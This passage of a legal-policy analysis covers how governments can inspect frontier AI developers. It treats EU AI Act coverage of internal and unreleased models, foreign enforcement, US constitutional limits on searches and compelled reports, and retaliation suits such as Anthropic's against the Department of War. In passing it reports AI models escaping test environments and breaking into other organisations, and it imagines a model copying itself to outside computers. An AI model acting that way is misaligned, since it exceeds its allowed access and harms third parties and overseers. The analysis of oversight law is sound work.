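*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, bases much of this argument on the Act's definitions and treats the result as a structural loophole. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that using its powers on unreleased models raises complex questions (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

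#### The case for covering models in testing

1. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use.
2. Development happens before release.
3. So the duty must already apply while the provider is training and testing the model.

The Commission told Soares that the obligations for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 52 also supports applying them before release. It requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criteria for systemic risk, and the developer can learn this before training ends.

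This argument is strong for a model that the developer later sells in Europe but weak for one that never leaves the company, because an internal model may never become a "general-purpose AI model" under Article 3(63). While a test is running, neither the developer nor the AI Office may know whether the company will release the model, and so whether the Act covers the test.

#### The case for covering models used in-house

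Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, analyses the text for and against covering in-house use. His more persuasive argument for coverage goes through AI systems:

1. A developer that puts a model to work in-house usually connects it to tools, code and data, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies it for its "own use in the Union".
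3. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
4. So the Act covers the model, even if no customer ever sees it.

The argument depends most on the third step, which is also the easiest to attack. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override the articles. Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's invoices would fit this exception, but one that writes the training code for next year's product probably wouldn't. A model that breaks into another company and reads its users' data would also be hard to fit under the exception, because it would probably affect those users'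 rights.

The words "in the Union" are a bigger problem for the Commission. The argument holds if staff in Dublin use the system, but a developer that restricts it to California has not put it into service in the EU. Pistillo notes that Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, such as research results sent to European staff. But that provision applies to systems, and the evaluation power in Article 92 applies to models, so the Commission would still need recital 97 to connect the two.

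#### The research exemption

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". The words "specifically developed" and "sole" make the exemption narrow. Under recital 25, any other system used for research remains subject to the Act, and product-oriented research is exempt only until the resulting system goes into service.

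The Act doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which separates scientific from product research by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but a model that makes training runs more efficient would not. He admits that scale is a doubtful guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and plainly scientific, and that pure research may later become part of a product. Still, OpenAI can't establish that its model is exempt just by calling it a research model.

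The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as temporary, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, to gather data and verify that a system complies. An unplanned break-in hardly fits that description, so this exclusion is a weak basis for arguing that an escape takes a model out of the exemption.

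| Model | Does the AI Act probably cover it? |
|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU, then escapes during a new test | Yes, because the testing exclusion applies only before release |
| Escapes during testing and later goes on sale in the EU | Yes after release, and probably for its earlier testing too |
| Used only in-house, by staff who include some in the EU | Arguably yes, if a court accepts recital 97 |
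| Used only in-house, outside the EU | Probably not |
| Built and used only for scientific research | No |

The Act therefore covers some incidents but not others that look just as bad. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the Act but that developers may not have to report future ones. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape in May, involving the code library RubyGems. That suggests the Commission already believes it has authority over at least some accidents in testing.

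Uncertainty over whether the Act covers an in-house model matters more for some inspection powers than for others. OpenAI is the provider of models it sells in Europe, so the Commission can ask how it secures them, and an honest answer may have to mention an escape from the same test environment. This gives the Commission a good reason to begin by demanding documents or information. An Article 92 order to open the in-house model is much easier to challenge, because the Commission would have to show that the Act covers that specific model.

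Excluding unreleased models fits the definitions better, but including them makes more sense for a law about systemic risk. A court could reasonably choose either reading for a model that European staff use. EU legislators could remove the doubt by copying California, whose SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

### Enforcing an order against a firm that is somewhere else

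Even if a court agrees that the law covers both the firm and the model, the regulator may be unable to collect a fine from a firm with no local assets. British and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' public penalties. French, Italian, Greek and Dutch regulators have imposed about €96 million in penalties on Clearview, which called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The Dutch regulator responded by looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, which might worry directors who travel to Europe.

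Regulators can also act through the companies that connect a firm to its users. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both had to consider the report but did not have to agree with it. Ofcom has a stronger power, since it can ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers and internet providers to stop serving a site.

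Blocking a firm punishes it for refusing to answer officials' questions, but it doesn't get them the information. This matters less than usual for testing DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes the weights and officials can download and test them without its permission. They would still have no access to the company's internal records. A block also can't recall copies of the weights that Europeans have already downloaded.

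Exclusion from the EU market is a powerful threat to a company that earns money there from a closed model, and most frontier developers would rather answer questions than lose that market. But even then the threat has limits. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and now uses a different one.

The threat has no force if the developer hasn't offered the model in Europe. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, from the think tank CEPA, argues that Anthropic had good reason to leave Europe out of the first release of Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, because placing it on the European market would have brought strict scrutiny. If that is right, the Act discourages companies from offering Europeans the models its inspectors most need to see. But CEPA also blames Europe's lack of AI expertise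 and Washington's distrust of its allies, and it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

### What the home state can do

A developer's own government can make foreign inspection harder without forbidding it. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The same month, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson warned large technology companies that they might break American consumer law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy European or British rules. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

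None of this stops a developer from obeying an order under the AI Act. Ferguson's letter was about speech and privacy, not model testing. But it gives the Commission a reason to hesitate before fining an American company, and gives the company a powerful ally if the Commission goes ahead. The American complaint has some merit, because the EU's strictest duties fall mostly on American firms. The obvious reply is that most of the largest firms are American, and that Europeans may set conditions for products sold to them.

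In September 2026 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave as a reason that "they're American companies".

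Anthropic appears to have complied. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and limited the model to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with the models that the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. As far as anyone knows, the request was not a legal order, but both companies knew that the June directive had taken two of Anthropic's models offline.

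The White House had a sensible reason for going first. A model that finds weaknesses in software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and each new group of testers could leak what it learns. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and a delay keeps very capable testers from finding problems before release. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, so developers could again give the institute early access.

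### Britain's institute and the fear of losing access

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests frontier models, often before release, but has no statutory right to see them. Developers can refuse access without breaking British law, so in September the institute could do little except acknowledge that it had no access to Anthropic's model.

Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposes giving the institute a legal power. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that he told the BBC on 6 December that if Britain had legislated, it might have "lost access to the frontier models". He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Officials reportedly have a narrower fear, that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

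The evidence on whether countries lose access to models is fairly reassuring. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, found no publicly released model that a developer had delayed or withheld from the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026, although the EU already had an AI law. Delays had been more common earlier. Meta, the worst case, had delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. But GovAI also found several models that were released only to selected organisations, and a country is most likely to miss out on those.

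The officials' fear is more plausible. The institute gets early access to models because developers trust it and find its results useful, and a company might become more guarded if the same testers could have it fined. The EU, which has a law, waited months for access to Mythos. A law tied to sales in Britain would also do little before release, when the institute does its most valuable work, because the developer would not yet be selling anything there.

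Britain lost access in September even though it had no AI law that could have annoyed anyone, which weakens the minister's case. The Labour MP Liam Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. As a compromise, the institute could keep its voluntary arrangements, and the government could have a reserve power to compel access only from a company that sells its models in Britain and has stopped cooperating. Reynolds is right that Britain has less leverage than the EU because its market is much smaller, but it probably has enough to demand access to a model that millions of Britons already use.

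### When one state orders access and another forbids it

Suppose that Norhaven, the invented firm, is American. The Commission orders it to let experts work with its weights. The US Commerce Department then privately tells Norhaven that it needs a licence before giving any foreigner access to them, and refuses to grant one. Inviting the experts to California would not help, because letting them use the weights there would still count as an export.

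In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced its repeal that May, before companies had to comply, but a later administration could reinstate it.

Norhaven will obey the American ban, because its managers could go to prison in the United States, whereas in Europe it risks a fine of up to €120 million. European courts are unlikely to accept the ban as a complete excuse, judging by how little Nuctech gained by citing Chinese law. American courts have been just as unsympathetic to firms that cite foreign law. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that an American court could demand evidence from two French aircraft makers even though a French law prohibited handing it over.

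This strictness is reasonable because if a foreign ban always excused a company, any government could protect its firms from inspection by passing one, and the firms would lobby for such bans. But a large fine would punish Norhaven for failing to do something it could not lawfully do, and it would not help the Commission get access to the weights.

The Commission should probably first ask whether Norhaven honestly tried to get a licence. If it did, the company should offer the best access that American law allows, such as tests that American officials run to the Commission's design, or an API without the usual limits. If a serious concern about systemic risk remains, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that Norhaven restrict or withdraw the model. That would still hurt Norhaven, but the EU's claim in this dispute is strongest when it is deciding what people may sell in Europe.

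A similar conflict over company accounts took well over a decade to resolve. American law requires a US board to inspect the auditors of every company listed in the US, including Chinese companies, but China refused to let the inspectors in. In 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board could not inspect for three years in a row. China signed an agreement in August 2022, inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time.

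The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors, and the two governments settled the terms, so the auditors did not have to choose which law to break. The EU could seek a similar agreement with Washington, but it would negotiate from a weaker position because European companies increasingly depend on American models, whereas American investors could easily do without Chinese shares.

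## Constitutional and fundamental rights

A developer that is clearly under a government's jurisdiction can still argue that an inspection violates its rights. Companies have many of the rights that people have, including, in the United States, free speech and protection against unreasonable searches. A rights claim can help a firm more than a trade secret claim because a court that finds a violation can stop the inspection, while a trade secret claim tends to win confidentiality or compensation at best.

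### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so the police usually need a judge's warrant to enter a building. In 1967 the Supreme Court applied this rule to inspectors in two cases. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, it ruled for a San Francisco tenant who refused to let a housing inspector into his apartment without a warrant. In *See v. City of Seattle*, it ruled for a man who kept fire inspectors out of his locked warehouse.

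The Court also made these warrants fairly easy to get. An inspector needs to show only that a building is due for a visit under reasonable general standards, such as its age or the time since the last inspection, and doesn't need evidence that the particular building breaks the rules.

*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) extended the warrant requirement to federal workplace inspectors, after the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned one away. The government warned that requiring warrants would remove the element of surprise. The Court replied that most businesses let inspectors in without one, and that a judge could issue a warrant without notifying the business first.

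There is an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which arose from a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, the Court allowed inspections of such industries without a warrant on three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners what inspectors may look at and by limiting the time, place and scope of visits.

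*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. A city ordinance made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. It noted that it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels.

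#### A statute for AI developers

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI developers. If Congress passed it with an added clause letting officials enter at any hour without a warrant and fining any firm that refused, the government would have to defend the clause by arguing that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry.

A court could treat the AI industry as closely regulated even though it has hardly been regulated. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said that a long history of regulation can't be the only test, because a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power would then not qualify. The majority in *Patel* also asked whether hotels pose a clear and significant risk to public welfare, and a model that can break into other companies' systems would meet that test much more easily. The government's case would be stronger if the same law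 also set detailed safety rules and required a licence, because calling the industry closely regulated would be circular if inspection were the only thing the law imposed.

The government would easily meet *Burger*'s requirement of a substantial interest, but it would be harder to show that inspections without a warrant are necessary. A junkyard can sell a stolen engine before the police come back with a warrant, and a developer could delete logs or swap one model for another. But testing a model takes weeks, so testers have little reason not to wait a few days for a warrant.

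Congress could avoid most of this argument by drafting the law differently:

- For routine visits, officials get a warrant based on a neutral schedule, for example two visits a year to every frontier developer and another after each serious incident.
- For records and access to models, the firm has a few days to take its objections to a judge before any penalty starts. In the meantime it must preserve the evidence.
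- The statute lists the premises, systems and records that officials may examine, and excludes employees' homes and personal devices.
- Officials may enter at once in an emergency, such as a model copying itself to outside computers.

A law with these features would very probably survive a constitutional challenge, and one without them might too, but Congress would be risking the whole inspection regime to save a few days. Standing supervision is harder, because evaluators who work in the building every day can't ask a judge before opening each file. It would be sensible to let a judge review the scope of their access at the start, and to let the firm object again only when the evaluators want something outside it.

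The Fourth Amendment would still apply if Congress left inspections to private verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act would. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required or encouraged them. But officials need no warrant to test a public chatbot through an ordinary subscription, because they are not searching anything private.

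European law puts less weight on a judge's prior approval. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a competition raid on a bakery company because no court had approved it beforehand and none could properly review it afterwards. Thorough review afterwards might have made up for the lack of prior approval. The AI Office's power to enter premises under Article 75a of the AI Act fits this approach, since a firm can challenge the inspection decision before the Court of Justice.

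### How much officials may ask for

An agency doesn't need a warrant to demand documents, and American courts give it wide freedom over how much it demands. The test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the FTC wanted salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. A demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need to suspect anyone and may investigate just to make sure that a company is obeying the law.

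OpenAI or Anthropic would have trouble using this test against the FTC's 50-page demands of October 2026. Records about security incidents are plainly relevant to whether a company misled its customers about security. The FTC's lack of general authority over AI safety would not help them much, because courts usually let an agency gather the facts before they decide how far its authority goes. A company can also object that a demand would seriously disrupt its business, but judges will rarely accept this from a company with billions in revenue and a large legal department. Such a company would probably achieve more by negotiating with FTC staff.

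The European Commission may demand only necessary information, and its demands must be proportionate. In 2020, during an investigation into Facebook's use of data and its Marketplace service, the Commission ordered the company, now called Meta, to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms or face penalties of up to €8 million a day. The terms included phrases such as "big question" and "not good for us", which people use when discussing almost any subject. Meta contested the order, arguing that the searches would return large amounts of irrelevant material, including employees' medical details.

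In October 2020 the president of the EU's General Court suspended the Commission's demand for Meta's most private documents until the Commission arranged a safer way to read them. The Commission then set up a virtual data room, where a few officials reviewed these documents with Meta's lawyers present before any could enter the file. In May 2023 the General Court rejected Meta's challenge entirely, and Meta appealed. The court had examined only the search terms that Meta specifically attacked, rather than the whole set, and accepted that a search may be necessary even if it turns up some irrelevant documents.

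The same method would work well under Article 91 of the AI Act, but it would cause the same disputes. If the Commission asked Norhaven, the hypothetical developer, for every message containing "jailbreak", it might get half the safety team's correspondence. A search for the name of one test in messages from the month before a release would be far easier to defend. Norhaven should challenge the search terms one by one and ask for a data room for private messages.

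A firm may do better by challenging the Commission's stated reasons. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled demands for information sent to several cement companies, including HeidelbergCement, because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely for the companies to judge whether the questions were necessary. The Commission can usually fix this by sending a more specific letter, so winning may only delay the demand.

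### Whether a report is compelled speech

The First Amendment protects against being forced to speak as well as against censorship, so a company can argue that a duty to report to the government is compelled speech.

Courts are most lenient toward disclosure requirements that cover only plain facts. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Some lower courts have since applied this test to disclosure requirements that serve other interests, such as public health.

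*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the reach of the *Zauderer* test. California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the test because the notices were about the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic.

California required large social media companies to tell its attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the state would publish the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this forced X to take positions on contested political questions. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest and which few laws survive,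 and found that the reporting rules would probably fail. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

A duty to publish how much computing power a developer used, or how many security incidents it had, is much closer to *Zauderer*, while a duty to publish its views on whether its chatbot spreads disinformation is close to *X Corp.* Assessments of catastrophic risk fall in between. Estimating the chance that a model could help someone make a pathogen takes judgment, but the judgment is technical rather than political, so a court could reasonably treat the estimate more like a fact. The Ninth Circuit may soon say more, because xAI also argues that California's training data law compels speech.

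#### Confidential reports

A government has a stronger defense against a compelled-speech claim if it keeps the company's report confidential. Readers of X's public report could not easily tell which definitions the company would have volunteered, whereas a confidential report doesn't present compelled statements to customers as the company's own. People also have to file tax returns, and nobody seriously calls those compelled speech.

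A law that keeps companies' reports confidential can still face strict scrutiny, though. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also from 2024, the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The law kept these assessments confidential, but the court applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to form and write down opinions about which content was harmful.

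That ruling makes a duty to write risk assessments harder to defend, but it needn't rule one out. Attack code and pathogen recipes are very different from the lawful articles and videos that concerned the court, and a rule limited to such dangers would be easier to justify, even under strict scrutiny. Officials face the least legal risk when they ask for measurements and existing documents, since neither requires the firm to express a new opinion. Evaluation access may be safer still, because officials who test the model themselves form their own opinion of the risk and the developer doesn't have to state one.

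### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give evidence against himself in a criminal case. Corporations don't have this right. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court reasoned that because a state creates a corporation and gives it privileges, the state keeps a right to check whether the corporation has abused them. There is also a practical reason, which is that most evidence of a company's offences is in its own records, and a company that could withhold them would be very hard to regulate.

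Employees keep their own privilege against self-incrimination, but it doesn't protect the company's records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Court held that a man who ran two small companies had to hand over their records even if the records incriminated him, although prosecutors couldn't tell a jury that he had produced them. If the FTC compels AI executives to testify, as it reportedly plans to, an executive who fears prosecution could refuse to answer. The company would then have to find someone else who could answer for it.

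EU law gives companies slightly more protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), the European Commission had questioned a French chemical company about a suspected cartel. The Court of Justice held that the company had to supply facts and existing documents, even if these helped to prove that it had broken the law. But the Commission couldn't force it to give answers that amounted to admitting the offence, because the Commission has to prove the offence itself. The Court therefore annulled some of the questions.

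This rule is a general principle of EU law, so it should also apply to demands under Article 91. The Commission might ask Norhaven the following:

| Question or demand | Does Norhaven have to comply? |
|---|---|
| How many times did testers get past the safeguards in June? | Yes, because it asks for a fact |
| Hand over the safety team's report to management | Yes, because the document exists, however damaging it is |
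| Who decided to leave the June test out of your reply, and when? | Probably, because it asks about events |
| Was the purpose of leaving it out to mislead the AI Office? | Probably not, because a yes would admit an offence |
| Did you fail to reduce systemic risk as the Act requires? | No, because proving this is the Commission's job |

A well-advised official would rarely need to ask the last two questions, because the Commission can draw its own conclusion if the report and the dates show what happened. The privilege therefore protects a developer from having to admit a violation but does little to keep evidence from officials.

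Individuals have more protection than companies. In *DB v. Consob* (2021), an insider trading case, the Court of Justice held that a person may stay silent if an answer could lead to a criminal conviction or a penalty that is criminal in nature. The court distinguished this right from the narrower rule for companies.

### Inspection as punishment

An inspection that satisfies all these tests may still be unlawful if officials ordered it to punish a critic. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a firm must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action (September 2026 ruling, extracted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Causation is usually hard to prove, because officials seldom admit to punishing someone and can nearly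 always give another reason.

#### Media Matters and the FTC

In November 2023 the watchdog group Media Matters reported that advertisements for major brands had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Several companies stopped advertising there. In May 2025 the FTC, under its chair Andrew Ferguson, demanded Media Matters' records in an inquiry into whether the group had colluded with advertisers.

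The FTC's demand was extremely broad. According to an order of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the agency requested every study of digital advertising that the group had conducted, sponsored or commissioned, and the data and code needed to reproduce it. The agency also requested the group's budgets and its communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation.

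A district judge blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters in August 2025, calling it "a straightforward First Amendment violation". In October the appeals court voted two to one against suspending her order. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) quotes the majority's criticism that the demand did not specify which law Media Matters might have broken. The judges left the FTC free to show later that it would have sent the demand anyway.

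On 16 April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters, explaining that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. The case ended on 4 May. Media Matters (2026) reports that the FTC promised never to send the group a substantially similar demand and confirmed in writing that the group was not a target. Media Matters called this a "complete and total victory". But the settlement meant that the appeals court never ruled on the FTC's appeal, so other firms have less to rely on than they might have had.

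Fighting the FTC was also burdensome for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets. It gave the agency more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten working sessions before it went to court, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The FTC dropped that demand on the same day. The lawsuit continued, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* describes appeals judges asking NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the advertising settlement had done.

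OpenAI and Anthropic now face demands from the FTC under the same chair as in the Media Matters case, but they would find retaliation harder to prove than Media Matters did. Their models had broken into other organisations three months earlier, which gives the FTC an obvious reason to investigate, and a demand for incident records intrudes less on speech than a demand for a journalist's notes. Anthropic could point to its public quarrels with the administration, but the FTC sent OpenAI a similar demand, which makes it harder to argue that those quarrels were the cause. A retaliation claim would be stronger if the FTC requested drafts of a company's policy essays or its messages with critics of the president.

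#### Going to court before complying

In *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that a subpoena which only a court can enforce harms nobody until a court enforces it, at least for demands that discourage people from associating with a group. Agencies use this argument against firms that want to challenge a demand they believe is retaliatory as soon as they receive it.

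First Choice runs pregnancy centres in New Jersey and opposes abortion. In 2023 the state's attorney general, who had received no complaints from the public about the group, demanded 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses and employers of most of its donors. Lower courts dismissed its lawsuit because no judge had yet ordered the group to comply.

On 29 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that First Choice could sue over the state's demand for donor information, but it did not decide whether the demand was lawful. The Court reasoned that the injury starts when the demand arrives, because donors who fear exposure may stop giving then. The state's offer of confidentiality did not change this, since donors may fear the officials themselves. In June, the Court formally returned the case to the appeals court for further proceedings.

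King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling a "new and potentially powerful tool" for companies that receive government demands. Its use to AI developers is probably rather specialised, because a demand for test results does not discourage anyone from associating with others. Norhaven would have a good argument for suing at once if a state asked which think tanks it funds, or which employees had signed an open letter about AI safety.

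It is also less certain how the ruling applies to federal agencies. First Choice sued under a statute that covers state officials. Under older cases, including a 1927 case about the FTC, companies must wait until a federal agency goes to court. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished those cases because the companies had complained only about future harm, which suggests that a company suffering harm now need not wait. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reported on 1 May that Media Matters had made this argument to the appeals court, but Media Matters settled three days later.

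#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most important retaliation dispute involving an AI developer concerned military use of its model, not inspection. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and gave its final refusal on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

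Hegseth relied on two statutes, which led to cases in two courts. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, decided on 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic's services, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Immediately after the ban, the department was still negotiating a contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press.

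In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. According to the extract of the ruling in Reason, Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still awarded it a place in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The department acted only after the company refused the contract term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the statute was aimed at deliberate deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions. She did not decide the free speech question.

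The rulings conflict less than they seem to. They concern different statutes, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the narrower one. The California judge was also reviewing much harsher measures. The majority's timeline is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but a failed contract negotiation doesn't explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to cut ties that had nothing to do with the military. Excluding Claude from military systems may well have been a purchasing decision, and the other measures punishment.

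Supporters of the government think the California ruling places too great a burden on the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an important supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. That uncertainty is a strong reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

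For inspection, the appeals court's distinction between speaking and refusing matters most. Suppose the Pentagon asked to examine a model's weights, Norhaven declined and explained why in a public letter, and the Pentagon then excluded it. The majority's reasoning protects the letter but not the refusal, so Norhaven would probably lose its free speech claim. It would have to argue, as Judge Henderson did, that the statute doesn't allow the exclusion. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly warns that companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

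Anthropic filed that request on 13 October 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the military can keep Claude out of its supply chain under one statute, although the California ruling set aside the designation under the other.

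## Inspection as a condition of doing business: banks and medicines

A bank that refuses its examiners, or a drug maker that refuses inspectors, can lose its whole market, while an AI company that refuses the Pentagon loses one customer. Banks and drug makers accept inspection as a condition of doing business, so officials seldom have to force entry or show that they suspect wrongdoing.

In return for accepting inspection, firms gain the trust of customers who can't check for themselves, such as depositors who can't audit a bank and patients who can't test a pill. The terms are public, so a new firm can read them before investing, though critics can fairly object that a company that has already spent billions on a factory has little real choice about them.

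### The bank examiner

The OCC, the regulator whose email breach made banks wary of sending it files, examines federally chartered American banks. The law, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, requires examinations as often as the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the agency, thinks necessary. Examiners can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The statute doesn't limit them to a list of records. Congress also lets a bank show its supervisor privileged legal advice without losing the privilege against anyone else, which removes one of the better reasons for withholding documents.

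The powers extend to a bank's affiliates, meaning companies under common ownership or control. If an affiliate refuses to let examiners in or answer their questions, the bank risks a fine of up to $5,000 a day and losing its franchise, or right to operate. The fine is small for a large bank, but losing the franchise would end its business. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can also go to prison for up to five years.

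Regulators assign examiners to the largest banks year-round. These teams read internal reports as managers produce them and meet the same executives repeatedly, so they can notice when an explanation changes. They may also come to see the bank's problems as the bank does. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision for its president and found its staff too deferential to the banks they oversaw. By then Congress had already barred senior examiners from working for a bank they had supervised until a year after leaving the agency. Uuk wanted a similar rule for the AI Act's outside experts.

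Banks pay for all this through fees, and the Comptroller can set examiners' salaries outside the usual federal pay scales. The law also exempts national banks from "visitatorial powers", an old term for the right to inspect a company's affairs, except where federal law or the courts allow it. State officials can sue a national bank but generally can't examine it. An AI developer facing document demands from the FTC and several states at once might gladly accept thorough federal supervision on those terms.

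### Who sees the findings

Examination reports, ratings and most correspondence with supervisors are "confidential supervisory information". The agencies treat these documents as their own property even when a bank holds copies, so a bank can't publish its rating, even a good one. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts examination reports from disclosure.

The secrecy exists mainly because bankers talk more freely if their answers won't be made public, and because news of a bad rating could cause a run that destroys a bank that might have recovered. But it also prevents depositors and investors from pressing a bank to fix a problem they don't know about.

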